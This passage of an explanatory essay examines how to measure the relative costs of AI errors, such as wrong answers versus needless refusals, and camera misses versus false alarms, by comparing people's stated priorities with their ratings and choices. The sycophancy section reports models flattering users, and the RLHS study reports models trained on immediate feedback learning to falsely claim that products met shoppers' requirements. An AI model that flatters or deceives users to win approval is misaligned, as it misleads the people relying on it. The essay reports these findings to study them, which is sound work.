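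The measures used in the first test probably didn't capture most of the qualities they were meant to. Factuality was measured by counting numbers and capitalised words, so an answer that invents a date and three names scores the same as one that gets them right. The count also had almost no connection with how factual readers found an answer, though they did find longer answers more factual. Cautious phrases were similarly unrelated to how safe an answer seemed. The first part of the comparison was therefore more or less a test of whether people who value facts like digits and capital letters, and people can value facts without liking either.

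Chen and colleagues also tried an intermediate measure that combined all their text features, including length and formatting, weighted by how well they predicted readers' impressions of each quality. The gain was 0.42, between those for the other two measures. This fits the idea that the apparent gap shrinks as the measure gets closer to what people perceive, although the differences between this measure and the other two were not statistically clear.

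The better result came from an exploratory comparison of measures, while the 0.09 came from the researchers' main planned test. A model's profile averages many people's judgements, so it is less noisy than a feature of a single answer, and this alone could make a relationship easier to detect. The gain of 0.93 points is also small on a 100-point scale. By comparison, answers one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher, whatever the person had said about their priorities.

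Most importantly for a designer who wants truthful assistants, neither measure tests whether an answer was true. If a model invents facts so fluently that most people believe it, it will get a good profile for factuality. People who value facts will then score it highly, and their ratings will match their stated priorities even though they have been misinformed.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked facts in 50 of the PRISM conversations. Only 12 of the answers they examined made factual claims, and 9 of those contained at least one error. In two cases the user had picked the answer with the most mistakes. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens. They also don't show that those users valued truth less than they claimed, because people's choices reveal what they want only as far as they can see how the options differ. Most of the errors were plausible, such as a slightly wrong number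 or an invented book by a real author.

### Priorities do not predict the penalty for refusing

Text features still helped identify things that mattered to people but that the survey had not asked about. Lists and headings raised scores, as did length. Phrases typical of refusals and disclaimers lowered scores by 2.14 points per standard deviation. This penalty was about half as large in conversations about controversial topics, where people may have expected or even wanted some reticence. Cautionary phrases had almost no effect. People may therefore accept a warning within an answer more easily than a missing answer. However, the program counted "I am an AI" along with real refusals, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the penalty.

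People's stated priorities did not detectably predict how heavily they penalised refusal language. Those who prioritised facts or safety were not clearly more forgiving of refusals. A survey of how much people care about truth therefore doesn't establish how often they want an assistant to decline.

People's statements matched their ratings more closely when both concerned the same specific thing, such as the length of an answer. In comments after a conversation, some participants asked for shorter or longer answers. Those who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in later conversations, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. These requests predicted the effect of length even after the researchers accounted for people's relative priorities.

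This evidence covers only length. A similar result for formatting was too uncertain to count as evidence, and the program that searched the comments detected complaints about refusals from only 3% of participants, too few for the same test. The program also found only about a fifth of the requests that a human reader found, and about a quarter of its matches were false.

Still, it suggests how to make a fair comparison for refusals. Suppose Dev says that a wrong answer is three times as bad as a needless refusal. By the formula in the first section, he should want an answer only when it has more than a 75% chance of being right. A researcher could then show him a series of questions, each with the assistant's chance of being right, and let him choose whether to take the answer. If he takes every answer above 60% and declines the rest, his choices imply a ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. This can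 be compared directly with his stated ratio of 3, because both weigh the same two errors in the same unit.

Dev should also do the exercise twice. If he stops at 70% the second time, his choices imply a ratio of 2.3, and much of the apparent gap may just be inconsistency.

### How much a few choices reveal

Inconsistency of this kind is a serious problem with real ratings. Chen and colleagues randomly split each person's conversations in half and estimated from each half how much that person rewarded length, refusal language and the other features. The estimates from the two halves were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.02. People seemed to have stable tastes, especially about length, but half a dozen conversations were far too few to measure them. When the researchers simulated people with stable tastes as strong as those estimated, the correlations were nearly as low.

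If one person's statements and ratings disagree, the ratings may be the unreliable part. The reasons people gave for their choices were much more consistent than their ratings from one half of the conversations to the other, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.76. This partly contradicts the assumption that behaviour shows what someone really wants while surveys are noisy. The reasons may still be wrong, since someone can give the same mistaken explanation every time.

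Predicting choices was just as hard. A model based on everyone's ratings, with no information about the individual, correctly predicted which of two answers a person would score higher in 65.8% of cases. Adding the person's stated priorities did not improve its accuracy. The most useful personal information, their comments from other conversations or their past taste in models, added only 0.13 percentage points, while a better general model added 1.11. Chen and colleagues report similar results from two other studies. PRISM-X, which went back to 530 of the PRISM participants two years later, found that training a model on an individual's choices was only marginally better than training it on everyone's. LiteraryTaste, in which 60 readers each chose from 100 pairs of creative texts, found that readers' stated tastes were of limited use in predicting their choices.

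Individual differences may still matter when people judge how bad different errors are. PRISM measured reactions to short chatbot answers, mostly on low-stakes matters. A person's attitude to wrong advice about medicines may be much firmer than their taste in answer length, and nobody in PRISM had to face the consequences of an answer they had scored highly.

### From ratings to use

A better test would let people live with an error for a while. *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett, 2019) took a step in this direction with a scheduling assistant that looked for meeting requests in emails. It compared two versions with the same 50% accuracy, one set to avoid false alarms and the other to avoid misses. The paper reports that the two versions differed greatly in how accurate people thought they were and how willing people were to accept them.

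The version that avoided misses appears to have done better. This would make sense for an email program, whose user can quickly ignore a false alarm but has to notice a missed request and enter the meeting by hand. People who used the two versions did not find them equally good, as the equal-cost rule assumes. But as with the burglar alarm in the study by Kay and colleagues, people might mind false alarms more if the assistant acted on its own, for instance by sending invitations.

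Drivers also show how much they mind false alarms when they choose whether to leave a car's warning systems on. Many cars sound an alarm when they drift out of their lane or approach another vehicle too fast, and the driver can often switch it off. Unlike a survey respondent, a driver who does so has heard the alarms and bears some of the risk of going without them. The choice is weaker evidence of how much drivers mind misses. Suppose a lane warning sounds 20 times a month for no good reason and misses one dangerous drift a year. The driver hears 240 false alarms a year but may never learn of the miss unless it ends in a crash, so the decision to keep the system on will depend mostly on false alarms. A manufacturer that made the system less sensitive until nobody switched it off would be responding to false alarms but not to misses.

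Correct warnings can also annoy people. A driver who habitually changes lanes without indicating may switch off a system that works as intended. Cyclists may benefit when a car stays in its lane, but they can't turn the system on or off, so their preferences won't appear in any record of how drivers use it.

To compare what drivers say with what they do, a researcher would have to ask them in advance how many needless warnings they would accept for each useful one. The car could then record how many of each they heard before switching the system off. Some of the cars should have the warnings off by default, because otherwise the data can't distinguish a driver who wants the warnings from one who never found the menu to turn them off.

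## Deciding what to act on when words and choices conflict

Dev, the invented user in the previous section, called a wrong answer three times as bad as a needless refusal, which implies a threshold of 75%, but his choices implied 60%. Setting the threshold between the two makes sense if both are rough measurements of the same preference. But his choices should count for less if he ignored the percentages on the screen, and his statement should count for less if he chose the number three arbitrarily, so the designer first has to find out why the two differ.

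### Why words and choices conflict

Apart from plain inconsistency, a conflict can have at least five causes:

| Cause | Example | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Poor self-knowledge | Someone describes a rule they don't follow | Their choices fit together, and they correct the description when they see them |
| Mismatched measure | Someone asks for facts, and the researcher counts digits | The gap shrinks as the measure gets closer to what the person meant |
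| No consequences | Someone in a survey accepts any number of false alarms | The answer changes when the person has to live with the alarms |
| Hidden falsehood | Someone likes an invented answer | The rating drops when they learn that it is false |
| Momentary want | Someone enjoys flattery and regrets it later | The rating changes after a day or two, or the person asks for help in resisting |

These signs are only clues, because a person who corrects a description after seeing their choices may just want to look consistent. Ratings can also have no consequences for the participant, such as when they score advice about a medicine they will never take.

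It makes sense to check first for a hidden falsehood and a mismatched measure. Both are easy to test for, and either can make a rating useless as evidence of how bad each kind of error is, even if the person was sincere.

### The case for following choices

People often take more into account when they choose than they can put into words. They may also have to give something up to make a choice, but not to say something that sounds good. A designer who follows people's choices doesn't have to claim to know their interests better than they do.

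Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested whether an AI can learn more about what someone wants from their choices or from their written instructions. The 267 American participants first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, such as a certain prize and an 80% chance of a bigger one. They could look back at those choices while writing instructions for an AI that would choose between similar lotteries on their behalf. Then they made 13 new choices themselves. Real money depended on both the choices and the instructions.

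The researchers gave the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 different information about each person and counted how many of the new choices it predicted:

| What the AI received | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Their choices on two easy pairs | 68% |
| Their written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from their choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

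Two choices were enough to match the written instructions if they came from the more difficult pairs. The AI reached 65% without knowing anything about the person. Instructions raised that to 71%, and choices raised it to 74%, a gain 1.5 times as large.

Much of the gap seems to come from how hard it is to write good instructions, because the ones Claude wrote from people's choices did about as well as the choices themselves. (The ones GPT-5.4 wrote were no better than people's own.) A researcher could therefore have software draft a statement from someone's choices and ask the person to correct it.

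Choices predicted more accurately than instructions for 46% of participants and less accurately for 28%, with the rest tied. When participants had to pick which version of the AI would act for them, only 56% picked the more accurate one, leaving out the ties, which is not clearly better than chance (p = 0.13). So letting each user decide whether the system should follow their words or their choices doesn't reliably select the more accurate one.

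Giving the AI both the written instructions and the choices doesn't resolve the conflict either, because which one it followed would depend partly on the model the designer chose. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the written instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%.

The results apply only partly to judgments about how bad different errors are. An answer with a 70% chance of being right is a kind of lottery, so a few well-chosen decisions about whether to accept such answers will probably reveal more than an instruction to "be careful". But two choices did as well as the instructions only at predicting other choices. They can't measure precisely how many times worse one error is than another, since two steps of the halving method in the fifth section still leave a quarter of the original range.

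Lotteries also have prizes in dollars, whereas researchers use the survey to measure the harm of a wrong answer. If they give people one point for a right answer and take away three for a wrong one, they decide how bad an error is instead of learning how bad people think it is.

The threshold formula also assumes that people weigh each outcome by its probability, and many participants didn't. Someone might prefer a certain prize to an 80% chance of a bigger one, but also prefer a 20% chance of the bigger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. The second choice is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so the preference should not reverse. Three quarters of the participants showed at least one inconsistency of this general kind. An error cost estimated from answers with an 80% chance of being right may not fit the same person's decisions when that chance is 20%.

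Finally, Ellis and Huang counted a prediction as correct if it matched a later choice. This test is reasonable when people can see everything that matters about the options, but it can't show that choices are the better guide when people choose something they will regret. They leave two such cases to future work: people who give too much weight to the present, and people who say what sounds respectable.

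### When ratings reward flattery

Ratings of an assistant's answers are weaker evidence than lottery choices, because users often can't see what is wrong with an answer and may like it because it matches their views. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for an AI's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too much.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the release was complete. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI trains its models by rewarding responses that score well on several signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that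 this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI had tried the GPT-4o update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release. It released the update based on the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision. It also promised to block future releases over such doubts, even when tests with users look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

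OpenAI made several changes at once and didn't train the model on ratings alone, so we can't tell how much of the flattery came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The decision to release the update is clearer evidence, because the company let favourable reactions from users outweigh a warning from its testers.

Controlled experiments have since shown that people can like flattery that affects their judgement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering AI. Those who talked to the flattering AI rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.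 Yet they trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. The preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that they also rated its responses 9% higher for quality.

The AI had only one side of these conflicts, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The other two experiments avoid this problem with invented versions of disputes in which online readers had judged the person to be in the wrong. Flattery had larger effects in those experiments, but the participants were only imagining themselves in the dispute.

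Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. These are the results of automated tests on three of the four versions:

| Instructions | Agreed with the user's stated view | Accuracy when a user kept objecting |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| None | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Put agreement before accuracy | 89.5% | 8.7% |

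In two more experiments, 200 people discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one of the versions, and 198 others got feedback on emails they had written. Participants rated the version that put accuracy first as less respectful and less satisfying than all the others. But the flattering versions did not score significantly higher than the ordinary one, and the quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly either. A designer who followed these ratings would reject the most accurate version but would have no reason to add flattery.

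The accuracy figures come from separate tests, while the conversations were about opinions or email drafts, so participants weren't necessarily rejecting the truth. They may simply have disliked being contradicted.

Many people also don't prefer a flattering AI. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI without knowing which was which. Asked which one they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the flattering one. Those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

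Whether people notice flattery seems to depend on what researchers ask them. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) reports that novices solving a technical problem mostly didn't notice how sycophancy affected a chatbot's responses. One blamed their own questions when the flattering chatbot offered no alternative ideas. But when researchers asked about sycophancy directly, in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated flattering chatbots as much more sycophantic than less flattering ones. Developers who collect satisfaction ratings could therefore also ask a question such as "Did the assistant point out any problems with your plan?"

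### The case for following statements

Someone who states a rule in advance can allow for things they won't notice later, such as a false answer that sounds true. They can also consider other people and protect themselves from temptation. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of crisps. The host may conclude that the guest wants more, while the guest is hoping the host will move the bowl.

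Kleinberg and colleagues built a mathematical model of such conflicts on websites. Each user has a considered side, which eventually wants to stop, and an impulsive side, which may keep going anyway. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a user wants to see five items on average. Each of these is worth 2 units to the user, and viewing any item, wanted or not, uses time worth 1 unit. Without impulses, the visit is worth 5 × 2 − 5 = 5 units.

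Now the website makes its content more tempting, so that after each item the user has a 75% chance of continuing on impulse alone. This adds an average of 0.75/0.25 = 3 unwanted items, so the user sees eight items and the benefit falls to 10 − 8 = 2. If the chance rises to 90%, the average number of unwanted items rises to nine and the benefit falls to 10 − 14 = −4. A user who foresees this will stop visiting.

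If the website had instead improved its content so that the user wanted eight items, the benefit would have risen to 16 − 8 = 8. Someone who knows only that visits grew from five items to eight cannot tell these cases apart. Similarly, people may return to an assistant because it helps them more or because it agrees with them more. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that websites use even small amounts of extra data to work out what kind of content they have. Asking a few users whether they were glad of the time they spent would be one way to get that data.

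Under the model, what a person really wants is what their considered side wants. That is plausible for crisps, but people's considered statements can also be too high-minded. A user may say they want an assistant that challenges every opinion and then find it exhausting, and it isn't obvious that their stated preference should take priority.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, go further and question whether the ratings used in training express users' preferences at all. People who rate answers for developers usually judge whether an answer is good of its kind, for example helpful or truthful, rather than whether they would want it themselves. The paper therefore treats ratings as evidence about a standard. In the authors' view, an assistant should follow an ideal of good assistance that everyone concerned has helped to negotiate. They also warn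 against confusing what people enjoy with what they think is right. Even if most users said they would enjoy an AI that writes copyrighted stories, that wouldn't settle whether it should write them.

On this view, the statement that an assistant should admit ignorance is better evidence about refusals than a low satisfaction score. But someone still has to decide what the ideal requires, and it would be hard to defend an assistant that met it in ways no user approved of. The researcher Sophie Bridgers argues in a comment on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, that an AI's action is by definition not in line with human values if no human endorses it even under the best conditions.

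A general wish for honesty also doesn't set a threshold. People's statements are therefore most useful for deciding which errors should count, and their well-informed choices for deciding how much each one should count.

### Asking again after people have seen the consequences

A third approach is to follow what people endorse once they know how things turned out. This directly addresses hidden falsehoods and gives momentary wants time to pass.

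*RLHS* (2025) tested a version of this in training. When language models learned from feedback given immediately after an answer, satisfaction rose while the real benefit to users fell, becoming negative in one task. The models learned to claim falsely that a product met a shopper's requirements, such as 8K resolution. When the feedback came after a simulation of what happened next, the models were more truthful and the real benefit improved. Because the consequences were only simulated, the experiment doesn't show how real users would judge an assistant in hindsight.

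Real users react differently when they recognise flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions about ChatGPT. Some people lost motivation and doubted their own work when they realised that their confidence had rested on flattery, but others valued the support. Designers have no good reason to dismiss the people who valued it as confused.

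Judging by a single outcome can also mislead. Suppose a user wants answers only when they are at least 75% likely to be right, and the assistant answers at 60%. In 60 of 100 such cases the answer is right and the user is glad to have it, so if asked after each case, the user would usually approve of a policy they had rejected. It is better to show the user all 100 cases together, 60 right and 40 wrong, and ask whether the assistant should have answered.

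Users never see some consequences. A person who doesn't apologise after talking to a flattering AI may never learn that an apology would have saved the friendship. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, people who used a flattering AI rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used a neutral one. Few people would notice so small a difference in their own lives, so users would need to see results from a controlled comparison.

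The assistant may also influence what people later endorse. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that interaction partly creates preferences, and that a system aiming only to satisfy them could succeed by changing what people want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that following what people would want if they were better informed is only a partial solution. It works when someone has learned something, but if the values themselves have changed, the later view is not necessarily better.

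Researchers can address these objections when the errors are factual. They can reveal which answers were false, show results for many cases at once, and have people judge answers from an assistant they have not been using. What people endorse after seeing this information is a better basis for a threshold than their original ratings or a general wish for honesty. When nobody can show the consequences in time, as with advice about a friendship, a rule that people stated beforehand is safer than a rating of how good the advice felt.

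### A user who asks for honesty but prefers a guess

Suppose Emil says in a survey that an assistant should be honest about what it doesn't know. Later he asks an assistant when a local bridge opened. He rates the reply "I don't know" 2 out of 5 and the reply "1931" 3 out of 5, although the bridge opened in 1937. Participants in the previous section's experiments similarly preferred false answers to refusals due to uncertainty.

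The researcher should first tell Emil that 1931 is wrong and ask him to rate both replies again. If his rating of the guess drops to 1, his words and choices never conflicted, and the designer should ignore the first rating.

If Emil still rates the guess 3, he may be judging something other than whether the assistant should have guessed. Perhaps he likes a short, direct reply, or is annoyed at having to look up the date himself. The researcher can ask him, "Should the assistant have given this answer?" If he says no, satisfaction was the wrong measure.

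If Emil says yes, the reason may be that a wrong date does him no harm. The researcher could repeat the exercise with something he will act on, such as the time of the last bus home. If he now prefers "I don't know" to an unreliable guess, he wants different thresholds for trivia and for bus times.

If he still wants the guess, he may just be impatient. The researcher can ask him again the next day and show him how often similar guesses were wrong. If he then changes his mind, he could choose a setting in advance that stops the assistant from guessing about timetables.

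If Emil still prefers the guess, he probably described his wishes badly. By "honest" he may have meant only that the assistant shouldn't pretend to know. The researcher can test this by offering a third reply, "I'm not sure, but possibly 1931." If he prefers it to the other two, the original choice left out the answer he wanted. The researcher could then use an exercise like Dev's to find out how likely a guess has to be before Emil wants to see it.

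## Combining the answers and testing the resulting system

Dev and Emil could each have their own threshold, if their assistant allowed it. But a car's camera needs one setting that affects everyone on the road, so someone has to combine hundreds of different answers into a single cost matrix. The method of averaging can greatly change how the camera behaves, even with the same answers.

### Three averages of the same ten answers

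Suppose ten people say how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. Nine answer 100 and one answers 1,000,000. The last column uses the first section's threshold formula:

| Average | Calculation | Result | The camera reports a pedestrian above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Add the answers and divide by ten | 100,090 | 0.001% |
| Geometric mean | Multiply the answers and take the tenth root | 251 | 0.4% |
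| Median | Put the answers in order and take the middle | 100 | 1% |

The arithmetic mean is 100,090, and the nine people who answered 100 contribute only 90 of that. The one person who answered 1,000,000 therefore determines the camera's setting almost alone, and the car would brake for almost anything. The geometric mean averages the number of zeros in the answers, here nine 2s and one 6. That average is 2.4, and 10^2.4 is about 251.

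Chan and colleagues averaged slider positions, so their published costs are geometric means. The passengers' cost of 10^4.74 for mistaking a human for road could correspond to an arithmetic mean anywhere from about 77,000 to 790,000, depending on how much the passengers disagreed. For external road users, the range is 559,000 to 918,000. Arithmetic averaging could therefore have widened the gap between the two groups or reversed it.

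The geometric mean also gives the same result whichever way the researcher asks the question. Suppose one person would accept 5 false alarms to prevent a miss and another would accept 500. The arithmetic mean is 252.5 and the geometric mean is 50. If the researcher instead asks how bad a false alarm is as a fraction of a miss, the same two people answer 1/5 and 1/500. The arithmetic mean is then 0.101, which corresponds to a ratio of only about 10, while the geometric mean is 1/50, which still corresponds to a ratio of 50.

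Using the median is like having people vote on every patch of the image, each according to their own threshold. The camera reports a pedestrian whenever a majority would. Nobody can gain influence by exaggerating, since the tenth person could write a trillion without changing the result. But a minority with strong views has no influence either. If four of the ten people answered 1,000,000, perhaps because they walk along a fast road every day, the median would still be 100, while the geometric mean would rise to about 4,000.

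The arithmetic mean gives the most influence to whoever gives the biggest number, while the median reflects the majority's answers. For a public road, the geometric mean seems the best starting point because it gives everyone some influence without giving anyone nearly all of it. The scale still needs a limit, and the researcher should report the median alongside the geometric mean. A large gap between the two suggests that some people feel very differently from the rest.

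The researcher also has to decide how much weight to give each person's answers. Chan and colleagues appear to have averaged all the answers together, so a respondent who completed fifty screens counted ten times as much as one who completed five. Passengers gave 54% of the answers, so they had slightly more weight in the overall average. Averaging each person's answers first and then giving both roles equal weight would fix both problems.

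### Separate settings

A designer can avoid averaging by letting each user choose. This suits an assistant whose wrong answers would harm only the user. For cars, the European expert group mentioned in the first section also recommended giving users some choice, with forms of consent that go beyond "take-it-or-leave-it".

But a passenger who adjusts the camera also changes the risk to pedestrians, who haven't agreed to the change. The German ethics commission accepted general programming that reduces injuries partly because it lowers the risk for every road user equally. Letting each owner choose a setting would not meet that condition, because a pedestrian's chance of being detected would depend on whose car came along. One compromise would let passengers choose only within limits that apply to every car. The limits would have to include both a minimum and a maximum sensitivity, since a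 camera that is too sensitive endangers the driver behind.

A car could also use different thresholds for different people outside it, such as a lower one for wheelchair users. This works only if the camera can tell them apart, which it could not do with the survey's single "human" category.

### Errors that fall on people nobody asked

No method of averaging includes people who didn't answer the questionnaire. Young children can't fill one in, and Chan and colleagues' respondents came from a limited region. Giving more weight to pedestrians' answers helps only if the pedestrians who responded resemble those who didn't.

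A researcher can at least count the errors separately for each group that suffers them. Suppose a camera misses 2% of people on foot and 10% of people in wheelchairs, and 1% of pedestrians use a wheelchair. The overall miss rate is 2.08%, almost the same as the rate for people on foot. Respondents who see only the overall rate may be satisfied with a camera that is five times as likely to miss a wheelchair user as someone on foot.

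It would be safer to set a maximum miss rate for every group before averaging the public's answers, then use the answers to choose among the settings that meet it. Someone still has to choose the maximum, and meeting it may cause more false alarms than most respondents want. But a minority shouldn't have to win a vote to get basic protection.

### Asking the same people again

People may also answer the same question differently a week later. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their details reordered so that people were less likely to recognise them. The researchers analysed the answers of 19 people in one study and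 52 in another.

In the larger study, people hardly ever changed their answer on three easy pairs. On three controversial pairs, 12% to 14% of answers differed from the person's usual choice. (The abstract gives 10% to 18% across both studies, while the discussion gives 10% to 15%.) Only 5 of the 52 people were consistent on all six pairs. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that about one person in five would contradict themselves if asked about a controversial pair twice.

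Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the experiment with more people and up to five sessions. The 404 participants who completed at least three sessions changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. But 1,410 people had started the study. Those who kept coming back and passed every attention check were probably more careful than most, so an ordinary survey might find more changes.

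Haste doesn't seem to be the main reason people change their answers. On one pair of patients in Boerstler and colleagues' study, people took an average of 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it. They also changed more often when their other answers implied that they considered the two patients about equally deserving.

Boerstler and colleagues see a difficulty here because close calls provide the most information about where a person draws the line. But changed answers on close calls have a limited effect on an error cost. When Clara misjudged only the last of her seven questions about cameras, her ratio barely changed. A changed answer on an easy question would be much more worrying.

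Random changes in people's answers also tend to cancel out in a group. Boerstler and colleagues argue that a 52.9% majority for one patient in a pair is uncertain because people's answers are unstable. But it is uncertain mainly because only 52 people took part. Even if everyone answered consistently, chance differences in who took part could move the figure by about ten percentage points either way.

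Changes don't cancel if they mostly go in the same direction. If the whole group moves its sliders half a step lower in the second session, the average cost falls by a factor of about three. The end of a scale can have a similar effect. A person who really wants the maximum of 1,000,000 can only slip downwards, so careless answers reduce the average.

When the average does move, the researcher has to decide which answers to use. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants relied on fewer of the patients' characteristics as the sessions went on. Their earlier answers are better if they were getting tired, but the later ones are better if they had worked out what mattered to them. The choices alone could not show which explanation was right, so researchers should ask survey participants who change an answer why they did so.

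The difference matters most for a system that learns one person's preferences. Keswani and colleagues trained small models to predict each participant's choices. For one type of model, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. In the least stable group, predictions also tended to get worse as more time passed after training.

A camera survey could repeat a few questions later in the same session and again a week later. Both kidney studies covered only days or weeks, but a car may be on the road for more than ten years. Surveying new people every few years would also be sensible, because the public may become more or less patient with self-driving cars after living with them.

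### Reporting a range

A researcher who tries different ways of averaging the answers, different question wordings and different survey dates will have several estimates of how bad the same error is. The researcher may not need to choose one, and it is often more useful to check whether they all lead to the same decision.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) took this approach with a risk score for bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a signature or to demand cash bail. The score uses the person's age and criminal history and comes with a recommendation, which the judge saw in a random selection of the 1,891 cases. A false positive means demanding cash from someone who would have caused no trouble if released on a signature. A false negative means releasing someone on a signature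 who then causes trouble, for example by failing to appear in court.

The researchers compared the judge deciding alone with a system that always followed the score, at every ratio from 0.01 (a false positive is a hundredth as bad as a false negative) to 100 (a hundred times as bad). For failure to appear in court, the judge made better decisions if a false positive was at least 1.63 times as bad as a false negative. For new violent crime, the judge made better decisions from a ratio of 0.35 upward. Below those values the comparison was inconclusive, so the score alone was not clearly better at any ratio.

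So someone who considers needless bail twice as bad as a missed court date and someone who considers it fifty times as bad can agree that the judge should decide, without settling which of them is right. For violent crime, the result favours the judge unless a crime is more than about three times as bad as a needless demand for bail. Many people presumably think it is, and for them the study's results are inconclusive.

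An inconclusive result doesn't mean that the judge and the score were equally good. Nobody can observe what people who had to post bail would have done if released on a signature, so the researchers could calculate only upper and lower limits for some of the differences. The figures also come from interim data covering about 40% of the trial's cases. The score was especially likely to recommend unnecessary bail for non-white arrestees, who could easily have little say in a survey about how much risk the public should accept.

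The same approach works for cameras. Suppose a survey produces these (invented) estimates of how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm:

| Estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of all answers | 25 |
| Median of all answers | 20 |
| Same people a week later | 22 |
| Different wording | 40 |
| Pedestrians only | 31 |
| Passengers only | 17 |

The researcher should report a range of at least 17 to 40, and a wider one if the survey was small. Camera B, with 2 misses and 150 false alarms, is better than camera A for any ratio above 15, so every estimate favours B. Suppose the engineers also offer camera C, with 1 miss and 180 false alarms. It avoids one more miss than B but adds 30 false alarms, so it is better than B only for ratios above 30. The estimates fall on both sides of 30, so the survey does not settle the choice between B and C.

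Asking more people won't necessarily settle the choice between B and C. A larger sample reduces the effect of chance, but not the difference between two wordings or between passengers and pedestrians. The researcher can instead compare how much harm each wrong choice would do. If the true ratio is 40, choosing B does as much unnecessary harm as 10 false alarms (40 − 30). If it is 17, choosing C does as much as 13 false alarms (30 − 17). B is slightly safer by this measure, but either choice is defensible.

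Ben-Michael and colleagues used a stricter rule to work out when a judge should follow the score, under which the judge's own decision stands unless following the score would be better even in the worst case. For a car, this would mean keeping the current setting unless another is better across the whole range. This prevents changes based on weak evidence, but it also favours whatever setting came first, even if that was the equal-cost rule, which may never have had good evidence behind it.

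### Showing people the consequences and asking again

A respondent who sees what a setting does may want a different one. Chan and colleagues want future surveys to have people judge both the costs themselves and what those costs lead to in actual scenes. One of their respondents noticed the same problem, writing that "in retrospect you will notice criteria that you spontaneously did not consider". Their survey had no second round, but their bird's-eye pictures would suit one.

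Each picture compares two cost matrices. It shows the area in front of the car as a wedge, with the braking distances for 30 and 50 km/h shaded. A grey cross marks a person the camera misses with both matrices, and a coloured dot marks a person it detects with only one. A separate pie chart shows the precision for humans.

These pictures would have helped external road users see that the camera overlooked more people when it used their costs than when it used the passengers'. But they may lead respondents to favour a very sensitive camera, because every overlooked person has a symbol on the road, while the false alarms appear only as a slice of a pie. A fairer picture would also mark each phantom pedestrian, especially those in the car's lane.

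Respondents might also adjust how heavily each error counts until the camera detects the particular people in the scene they are shown, and those weights may work badly on another street. The German commission also objected to weighing identifiable victims against each other. So the website should show results from many scenes, and the researchers should test the final weights on scenes that no respondent has seen.

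Suppose Nadia, answering as a pedestrian, rates nearly every mistake as fatal. In the second round she learns that her camera overlooks more people than one based on milder ratings. She is unlikely to find the cause among 30 sliders. The website could instead let her choose from a few cameras, showing how many people each overlooks and how many needless stops it causes, and use her choice to adjust the ratings.

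Some people will change their answers whether or not they see any consequences, as the kidney studies found. The researchers should therefore ask all the respondents again, but first show the results to a random half. Only the difference between the two groups can be attributed to seeing the results.

Chan and colleagues also recommend supplementing such surveys with driving simulations. People can learn little from a photograph about what a needless emergency stop is like, and those who have experienced ten in a simulator may judge false alarms more harshly.

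### Testing the whole car

A well-considered answer about the camera may still be wrong for the car as a whole. In their discussion of industrial use, Chan and colleagues say that more work is needed on judging the camera as part of the vehicle, making the survey questions clear, and perhaps comparing the camera with human perception.

An invented example shows how much the rest of the vehicle can matter. Suppose the car also has radar. The radar lets the car ignore 90% of camera B's 120 extra false alarms, and it would detect 4 of camera B's 8 extra pedestrians even if the car used camera A. Camera B then causes only 12 more needless stops than camera A and prevents 4 more failures to react to a pedestrian. It is the better choice if such a failure is more than 3 times as bad as a needless stop, whereas without radar the failure would have to be more than 15 times as bad.

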